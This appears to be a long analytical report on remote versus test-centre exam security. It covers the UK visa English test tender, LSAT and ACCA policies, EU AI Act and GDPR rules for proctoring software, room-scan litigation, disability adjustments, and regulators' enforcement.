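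The ministry scores bids 60% on quality and 40% on price. The questions on identity verification, integrity and security carry 4% each, or 12% together, compared with 10% for social value, which covers wider public benefits. A separate question on AI is worth 1%. If one bidder scores ten out of ten on each of the three security questions and an otherwise equal rival scores six, the rival loses 4.8 points in 100 but, under the usual scoring formulas, could recover them by bidding roughly 12% less. These weights may make the process look laxer than it is, because bids must also reach a minimum standard on critical questions and the ministry can ask bidders to demonstrate their systems.

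### The IELTS consortium's withdrawal

On 17 March 2026, IELTS, the best-known provider of visa tests, withdrew from the competition. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the British Council and IDP run IELTS together. According to The PIE News' *IELTS withdraws from HOELT bid over test security concerns* (2026), the consortium objected that candidates would choose where to sit the test instead of going to a supervised venue, and that the plan relied on "unproven technologies and practices". It had supported the original plan, which it understood to combine digital safeguards with human supervision, but said the ministry had moved to a less well-evidenced model during the tender. The notices support its claim that the plan changed, since they still included test centres in September but had dropped them by November.

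The ministry replied that it was still looking for a provider able to meet the highest standards of data security and fraud prevention. Michael Goodine, who runs a test-preparation business, told The PIE News that withdrawing made sense if IELTS could not deliver a secure remote test, but he doubted that every bidder had the same problem. Susan Kinnear, an expert on English proficiency at the University of Dundee, told Times Higher Education (*IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears*, 2026) that a digital-first test would be appropriate only with strong evidence on governance and independent research to verify its results.

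A month later Cambridge published its paper on remote language testing. Lee and colleagues write that they are not arguing against remote testing, and they set out six principles for it: testing what matters, rigorous security, standard conditions, human involvement, fair participation, and scores that mean the same at home and in a centre. Several of these apply directly to the visa test. They consider remote tests more vulnerable to malpractice than centre tests, and think it may be premature to rely solely on remote delivery before providers know how to meet the needs of disabled candidates. They suggest offering both, because applicants without a suitable computer, a stable connection or a quiet room could not take a remote-only test.

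These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on principle rather than data. Cambridge is unusually well placed to provide data, because the home and centre versions of IELTS Academic share a scale and a purpose. If it published the rates of score holds, confirmed cheating and later retests for each version, outsiders could see how much less secure the home version is. It could also explain why it considers a remote IELTS secure enough for university admission but not a remote visa test. According to The PIE News, IDP's explanation is that migration tests need the highest security available.

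### Who gains from which answer

Nearly everyone who has spoken publicly about the visa test has an interest in it. The IELTS partners earn fees from the visa tests that the new one would replace, and they have a worldwide network of centres that a remote competitor doesn't need. By withdrawing, they gave up a chance at a very large contract, which makes their objection more credible. But they gave up less if they expected a company with a cheaper remote product to win anyway. IELTS has also had a failure unrelated to where people sit the test. In June 2026, Ofqual fined it £875,000 after problems with an automated system led to the wrong marks on nearly 100,000 tests, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026).

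On the other side, Duolingo, which sells an English test that people take only remotely, publicly welcomed the ministry's plan. In *Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?* (2026), PrepEx calls Duolingo the most visible possible contender, but found no confirmation that it had made a final offer. PrepEx and Goodine both sell English test preparation. Dalrymple (2026), who writes for PSI, a company that delivers tests, argues in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure* that layered security can widen candidates' choice without weakening trust in results.

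Members of Parliament raised the same doubts in a debate on 3 June 2026. Blake Stephenson, the MP for Mid Bedfordshire, argued that remote tests were very vulnerable to organised criminals, and pointed out that Britain does not allow remote-only driving theory tests or school exams. Daniel Zeichner asked whether a remote test could be as secure as a supervised one. Zeichner's constituency, Cambridge, is home to one of the IELTS partners, as The PIE News' *MPs slam HOELT as debate over international students continues* (2026) notes. Such connections do not make the critics wrong, because their central complaint, that nobody has shown a fully remote visa test to be as secure as a supervised one, can be checked independently.

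### No winner by late November 2026

The ministry had expected to choose a supplier by 16 November 2026 and start the contract on 1 December. According to PrepEx, Lord Collins told the House of Lords on 25 November that officials were still examining how bidders would verify test takers' identities. As of 26 November, there was no award notice on the public record. The ministry has not published a list of bidders, though The PIE News understood in June that several leading providers were still competing.

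In a 31 March answer in the Home Office's *Immigration* (2026), Tapp said the ministry would complete a full cyber security assessment before any decision to formally include remote testing. This suggests that the remote format is less settled than it appears in the tender. The tender also lets the ministry change or abandon the plan.

The launch date ministers have indicated, late 2027 or early 2028, looks tight. If testing starts on 1 December 2026 and takes the full 15 months, it will end at the beginning of March 2028, and any delay in the award would push that back. Meanwhile the old tests must continue. In *SELT 2019* (2024), the Home Office extended PeopleCert's concession for visa tests in Britain only to 5 November 2026, and Pearson's to 3 November.

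### The effect on access

Before it acted, LSAC studied how long candidates would have to travel to a test centre. Of the people in the United States who took the LSAT in November 2025, 93% lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours. At those rates, in a sitting with 25,000 domestic candidates, about 1,750 would have to travel for more than an hour, including about 75 who would have to travel for more than three. These figures don't cover candidates abroad, or the cost to those who must pay for childcare or lose a day's wages. Kilian (2026), in *No Room for Flexibility*, accepts that cheating is a real concern but worries about students who already face many hurdles on the way to law school.

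The burden is much heavier for candidates in mainland China, where LSAC no longer offers the LSAT. Honest candidates there have to travel abroad to take it because other people cheated.

The three bodies treat exceptions quite differently.

| | LSAT | ACCA | UK visa test (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | Test centre | Test centre | Anywhere with secure conditions |
| Candidates far from a centre | May apply to test remotely if more than 180 miles or three hours away | Remote exams only in countries without a centre | Not applicable |
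| Disabled candidates | Remote test if a centre cannot provide the adjustment | Adjustments in centres | Details not yet published |

ACCA's rule depends on the country, so a student who lives a day's journey from the only centre in a large country must still travel there. LSAC's rule depends on distance, which suits such candidates better. The providers also disagree about what a centre can do for disabled candidates. LSAC sends candidates who need a human reader to remote testing, because two people speaking aloud would disturb others in the room. Lee and colleagues say that some support staff, such as scribes, are available only in centres. A test offered only in centres or only remotely will not accommodate some of these candidates. According to PrepEx, the Home Office has acknowledged to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that some people or places may need another arrangement.

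Exceptions also attract people who want to cheat, because an exception becomes the only way to test at home. LSAC asks for documents and promises heightened security and a live proctor for everyone who tests remotely, as Krinsky explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. ACCA cancels the result and gives no refund if a student sits a remote exam outside the country on the booking.

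### The limits of test centres

Krinsky wrote that testing in centres "is not a panacea", and the evidence supports this. Caveon's undercover candidates got phones into about half of the centres they tried. Smart glasses, which can contain a camera and a display, may be even harder to spot. At a centre, candidates have to carry a device past staff who are allowed to inspect it, whereas at home it can already be in the room, but this makes centres safer only if staff check.

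Test centre staff can also help candidates cheat. In 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating on the TOEIC, an ETS English test then used for British visas, and filmed invigilators helping candidates in test centres. A corrupt invigilator can help a whole room, while someone cheating at home usually helps nobody else. Remote proctoring makes such corruption harder because a provider can assign proctors at random and, as Lee and colleagues note, review their work more easily.

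Centres make collusion easier to find afterwards, because a provider can compare only candidates who shared a room. A room of 40 has only 780 pairs, so a match with a 1 in 78,000 probability of occurring by chance would be enough to act on, instead of the 1 in 50 million needed when comparing every pair among 1,000 candidates.

The TOEIC case also shows what can go wrong after a breach. PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students of cheating* reports that the Public Accounts Committee concluded the Home Office had rushed to accuse students without checking whether the evidence was reliable. The committee published its findings in 2019 in *English language tests for overseas students*, and in June 2026 it wrote to the Home Office again, about the remote test. A remote test could protect accused students better than the old centres did, because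 it can keep a full recording of each session, and Lee and colleagues point out that detailed records help people who appeal. But the recordings will help only if the Home Office lets accused candidates see them.

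## Laws, standards and regulators

Whether an accused candidate can see a recording depends partly on the law. No single law covers exam security, so a provider with candidates in many countries has to follow each country's AI, privacy and disability laws, as well as the conditions of any regulator that recognises its test. The EU has the most detailed rules on the software itself.

### Exam software under the EU AI Act

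The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, four of which concern education: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what people have learned, deciding which level of education suits them, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but they must manage the risks, document how the systems work, keep logs, test for accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

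The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories of the EU AI Act. Under the draft, AI proctoring software is high-risk whether it works live or on recordings, and whether candidates sit the exam at home or in a hall. AI marking is high-risk if the mark counts towards a final result. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

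The draft exempts software that matches a candidate's face to an identity document, if a proctor decides what happens next. It also exempts software that a proctor uses only to check an existing suspicion. The second exemption would rarely apply, because in most remote proctoring the software flags a candidate first and a person then reviews the flag. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's rule that software that profiles people is always high-risk, since comparing a candidate's typing with that of known cheats looks much like profiling.

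Plagiarism checks on homework are not classed as high-risk because students do the work unsupervised. A text detector used on essays from a supervised test would probably be high-risk, because the suspected cheating happened during the test. Checks on coursework are therefore subject to lighter rules, although students usually have no recording or typing log of that work to offer in their defence.

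Independent test companies face the most uncertainty. Annex III covers monitoring "in the context of or within" educational and vocational training institutions, and in all three of the draft guidelines' examples of high-risk proctoring, such an institution uses the software. Software that monitors a university's own exam is clearly covered, but the draft does not settle whether the same is true for an English test that a private company sells to university applicants. Recruitment tests are a clearer case because a separate category covers AI that evaluates job candidates. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and the Commission has set no timetable for adopting them.

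### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for exam software were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and gives late technical standards as one reason for the change. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

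| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers for national authorities |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk exam software |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

*The EU AI Act* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, gives the enforcement date and says each country must first set up its authority.

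Software already in use before 2 December 2027 has to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties only once its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A company could launch a proctoring system in November 2027 and owe none of these duties until it significantly redesigned the system. That gives it a reason to leave old software alone, which is a poor incentive when cheating methods change quickly. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, also covers companies outside the EU that sell their systems there.

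### The ban on reading candidates' emotions

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply this ban to online exams. A university may use software that tracks where candidates are looking to detect unauthorised material, but not if the software also infers that they are anxious. The ban protects applicants taking admission tests as well as enrolled students. The Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health, so a university could hardly use it to justify inferring emotions to detect exam fraud.

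The ban probably doesn't weaken exam security much. Honest candidates often feel anxious about remote proctoring, so a system that treated anxiety as suspicious would flag many of them. The ban applies only to AI, and a human proctor may still think a nervous candidate looks guilty. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, while the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%.

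### Face and room recordings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept after Brexit apply to any recording of an identifiable candidate. The provider needs a legal basis for the recording, must tell candidates what it collects and why, and may not keep the data longer than necessary. Stricter rules apply to biometric data, such as the facial measurements that software uses to confirm identity. The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, so consent is a weak legal basis when candidates who refuse cannot take the test. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of the proctoring software Respondus, partly because the university had no valid legal basis for processing biometric data.

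Candidates can also ask for copies of their data. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, but that the exam questions are not. A provider can therefore give candidates their answers while keeping its item bank secret. The same reasoning should cover a webcam recording and a proctor's notes on it, which would be more useful than the answers to someone accused of cheating.

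The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone, as cancelling a visa applicant's score surely does. Providers usually answer that a person makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a computer-generated score can count as the decision if the organisation that receives it relies heavily on it. A provider whose reviewers usually agree with the software may therefore be making automated decisions under the GDPR, even if a person signs off every case. Reviewers sometimes accept the software's mistakes, as Duolingo's proctors initially did with half of the false alerts in its experiment.

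### The American room-scan case

In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a student challenged room scans before a US federal court in Ohio. About two hours before a remote test in February 2021, the university told Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student, that a proctor would check his surroundings. He replied that he had confidential tax documents in the room and no time to secure them. He then filmed his bedroom for less than a minute. Other students taking the test could see such scans, and an outside company kept the recording.

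The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The university argued that a scan was not a search because scans were routine, brief and under the student's control. The court disagreed, since the camera showed the inside of a home that the public could not otherwise see. It then weighed four factors to decide whether the search was reasonable:

- The student's privacy interest was strong, because the scan took place in his home.
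- The intrusion was small, but short notice, uneven use of scans and the lack of alternatives counted against the university.
- The university had a legitimate interest in honest exams.
- The university offered little evidence that scans worked, beyond arguing that they might deter cheating.

Only the interest in honest exams favoured the university, which lost. Better evidence might have helped it on the last factor, but the published trials would not have provided that evidence, since Caveon's undercover candidates often had someone else in the room who went unnoticed.

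The ruling did not ban room scans, and the judge limited the remedy to Ogletree, the only student known to have objected. According to *Big Update* in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter that favours proctoring, the final order allows the university to scan even his room if it offers a reasonable alternative or he expressly consents. The university changed its policy, and the state of Ohio appealed. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that the appeal closed on 4 December 2023, but not how it ended.

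The newsletter also argues that the university might have won if it had required scans for every remote test. That is plausible because the judge criticised the university's uneven use of scans, but a uniform rule would not have weakened the student's privacy interest in his home.

The case matters most to public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains that the ruling depended on Cleveland State being a public university. LSAC and ETS are private organisations, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) advised private test administrators to consider whether state privacy law gives candidates similar rights. A state licensing board that required a home exam would face more legal risk than a private provider. It could reduce that risk by also offering seats in a test centre, which would give candidates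 a real alternative to the scan.

### Disabled candidates

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires anyone who offers exams for admission, licensing or certification, including private companies, to make them accessible. Under federal regulations, the results should reflect a candidate's ability rather than an impairment, which is close to what measurement researchers mean by validity. In 2014, LSAC agreed to pay $7.73 million to settle claims about its treatment of disabled candidates and to stop flagging the scores of those who had received extra time. Britain's Equality Act also requires reasonable adjustments, but allows an exam body to keep the standard of competence that its exam tests.

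AI makes it harder to decide what a reasonable adjustment is. Dictation, word prediction and spelling tools increasingly use the same technology that providers want to keep out of their exams. An accountancy exam could allow a dyslexic candidate to use a spelling tool because the exam does not test spelling, but in an English writing test the same tool might do part of what the test measures. In either case, the provider would have to make sure the tool could not also write the answer.

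Security checks also need adjustments for disabled candidates. While defending room scans in court, Cleveland State said that proctoring programs were sometimes inappropriate for disabled students. If a candidate has involuntary eye movements, the provider can tell reviewers before the test to ignore gaze alerts for that session. The reviewers do not need to know the diagnosis, and the candidate does not have to explain it for the first time during a cheating investigation. This reduces security somewhat, because the provider gives up one of its checks for that candidate.

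### What professional standards ask

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main professional rules for American tests. NCME publishes them with the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association (APA). The current edition dates from 2014, but its demands still fit the AI problem well. As Burstein and LaFlair summarise them, providers should collect five types of evidence that their scores mean what they claim:

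- whether the test's content matches the construct
- how candidates arrive at their answers
- whether the items work together as intended, and in the same way for different groups
- how scores relate to outside measures, such as university grades
- what happens when people use the scores

Secret AI help weakens all five kinds of evidence, but the most direct way to look for it is through the second, which concerns how candidates think as they answer. Researchers have traditionally studied this with methods such as eye-tracking, usually in a small group of volunteers. Volunteers have no reason to cheat, so to support a score from a home test, a provider also needs evidence from the live test itself, such as typing records.

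Under the *Standards*, a provider that withholds or cancels a score over suspected misconduct should tell the candidate what type of evidence it has and how it investigates, and give them a timely chance to respond.

The Association of Test Publishers, a trade body, issued guidance on AI in 2024. It draws on a four-part risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an organisation decides who is accountable for an AI system, identifies the system's benefits and risks in its particular use, measures them, and acts on the results. For test security, Burstein and LaFlair recommend that human proctors verify an AI system's decisions about cheating. Their employer, Duolingo, has shown that the instructions those proctors receive matter a great deal. Neither the *Standards* nor the association's guidance has legal force, though a court or regulator may use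 them to judge whether a provider acted reasonably.

### How regulators enforce their rules

Ofqual can enforce its rules directly, because English exam boards must meet its conditions to stay recognised. It can fine them, impose special conditions or publish a rebuke, which is a newer measure. According to FE Week's *Ofqual's doing fine with record annual penalty haul* (2026), Ofqual imposed special conditions 23 times in the last financial year and opened four investigations. In the following quarter it issued £1.145 million in fines.

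Most of that was the £875,000 fine on Cambridge English over IELTS. The fault was in software that compared candidates' typed answers in the listening and reading papers with a list of correct answers. Ofqual stressed that it used no machine learning. The software marked 93,865 responses wrongly between August 2023 and September 2025, and 62,794 people received incorrect results in one or both papers. For 21,717 of them the overall score was also wrong, in most cases too low. Cambridge English did not notice until it updated its error-monitoring system in September 2025.

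The damage to visa decisions seems to have been small. FE Week's *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* reports four cases in which a wrong result affected eligibility, and all four people later retook the test and passed. Ofqual reduced the fine because Cambridge English cooperated and settled. The company also spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation and prevention, about seven times the fine. The cost of correcting mistakes may therefore be a stronger incentive to check marking than the fine.

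The marking software would probably not count as AI under the EU's law, because it applied answers that people had written. Ofqual's conditions still applied because they concern whether results are correct, whatever technology produces them. That makes them a better model for regulating AI marking than rules that depend on the definition of AI. But Ofqual acted only after Cambridge English reported the problem, and a regulator cannot easily find errors that a provider has missed.

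Accountancy regulators have concentrated on exam candidates and their firms. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, has called cheating in professional exams a "live issue", according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's article *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). In 2022 the accounting firm EY agreed to pay US regulators $100 million because employees had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had misled investigators. Britain's Association of Taxation Technicians has kept online exams but explicitly bans AI tools and can disqualify candidates who use them. A written ban means candidates can't excuse cheating by saying the rules were unclear, but the ban alone doesn't detect it. In none of these cases did a regulator punish an exam provider for failing to stop candidates from using AI.

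### Restrictions by AI companies

AI companies can also limit cheating by refusing to help during an exam. More than 13 million students registered for the June 2025 gaokao, China's national university entrance exam. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies switched off their chatbots' photo-recognition features during exam hours, according to Bloomberg and other news outlets. This measure suits the gaokao because all students take the exam over the same few days. They take it in supervised halls, so the shutdown was only an extra precaution, and there appear to be no figures on how much cheating it prevented.

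The measure would be much harder to apply to a test that runs throughout the year and around the world, such as the TOEFL. Companies would have to disable popular features almost permanently, affecting millions of people who are not taking a test. They also cannot switch off models that people have downloaded, and even a small open model did very well on the Korean maths exam. A provider could instead ask companies to refuse to answer its live items, but it would have to share the items or digital fingerprints of them, which would create a new way for them to leak. Help from AI companies is welcome, but providers should not rely on it.

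### Proof, disclosure, appeals and audits

A provider's most important choice is how much proof it needs before it penalises someone. Suppose that punishing an honest candidate does k times as much harm as letting a cheat go. Punishment then does more good than harm only if

probability that the candidate cheated > k / (k + 1)

If punishing an honest candidate is as bad as clearing a cheat, the threshold for a penalty is a 50% probability of cheating, and if it is 19 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. The lower threshold might suit cancelling a score with a free and prompt retest, and the higher one a ban that the provider reports to universities. In a supervised test, a text detector's flag can fall short of both if there is no other evidence. A higher threshold lets more cheats go, which matters most in exams for jobs such as nursing. For these exams, a supervised retest is often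 the best response because it protects the public without requiring proof of guilt.

Test providers should tell all candidates the rules, the kinds of evidence they use and the standard of proof. A candidate accused of cheating also needs to see the actual evidence. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it can show cheats how the provider caught them or expose live test items. To limit these risks, the provider could keep its exact alert thresholds secret and let the candidate view sensitive material under supervision. Providers could also publish how many scores they hold, cancel and later restore. They may fear that high numbers would make them look less secure than a competitor that publishes nothing, so a regulator could require the same figures from all of them.

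Ofqual requires exam boards to offer appeals against results and malpractice decisions, but appeals correct only some errors. Suppose a provider penalises 1,000 people, of whom 100 are honest. If half of the honest people and a fifth of the cheats appeal, the provider must hear 230 cases. If the appeal panel clears 80% of the honest appellants and 10% of the cheats, it will restore the scores of 40 honest people and 18 cheats. The other 60 honest people will still be penalised, 50 of them because they never appealed. Short deadlines, high fees and letters in difficult English deter more honest people from appealing. Appeals also take staff time, and a provider that lowers its error rate will have fewer to hear.

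Regular audits can find errors that nobody complains about. In the IELTS case, about 63,000 of 7.7 million tests (0.8%) needed a corrected result. Having people re-mark 500 tests chosen at random would have given a 98% chance of finding at least one error, assuming the errors were spread evenly. For decisions about cheating, an auditor could review a random mix of flagged and unflagged sessions without knowing which were which. This costs more than checking answers against a list, and an outside auditor would have to see live items. But an auditor with no stake in the result would avoid the kind of conflict of interest that California's auditor criticised in the bar exam.
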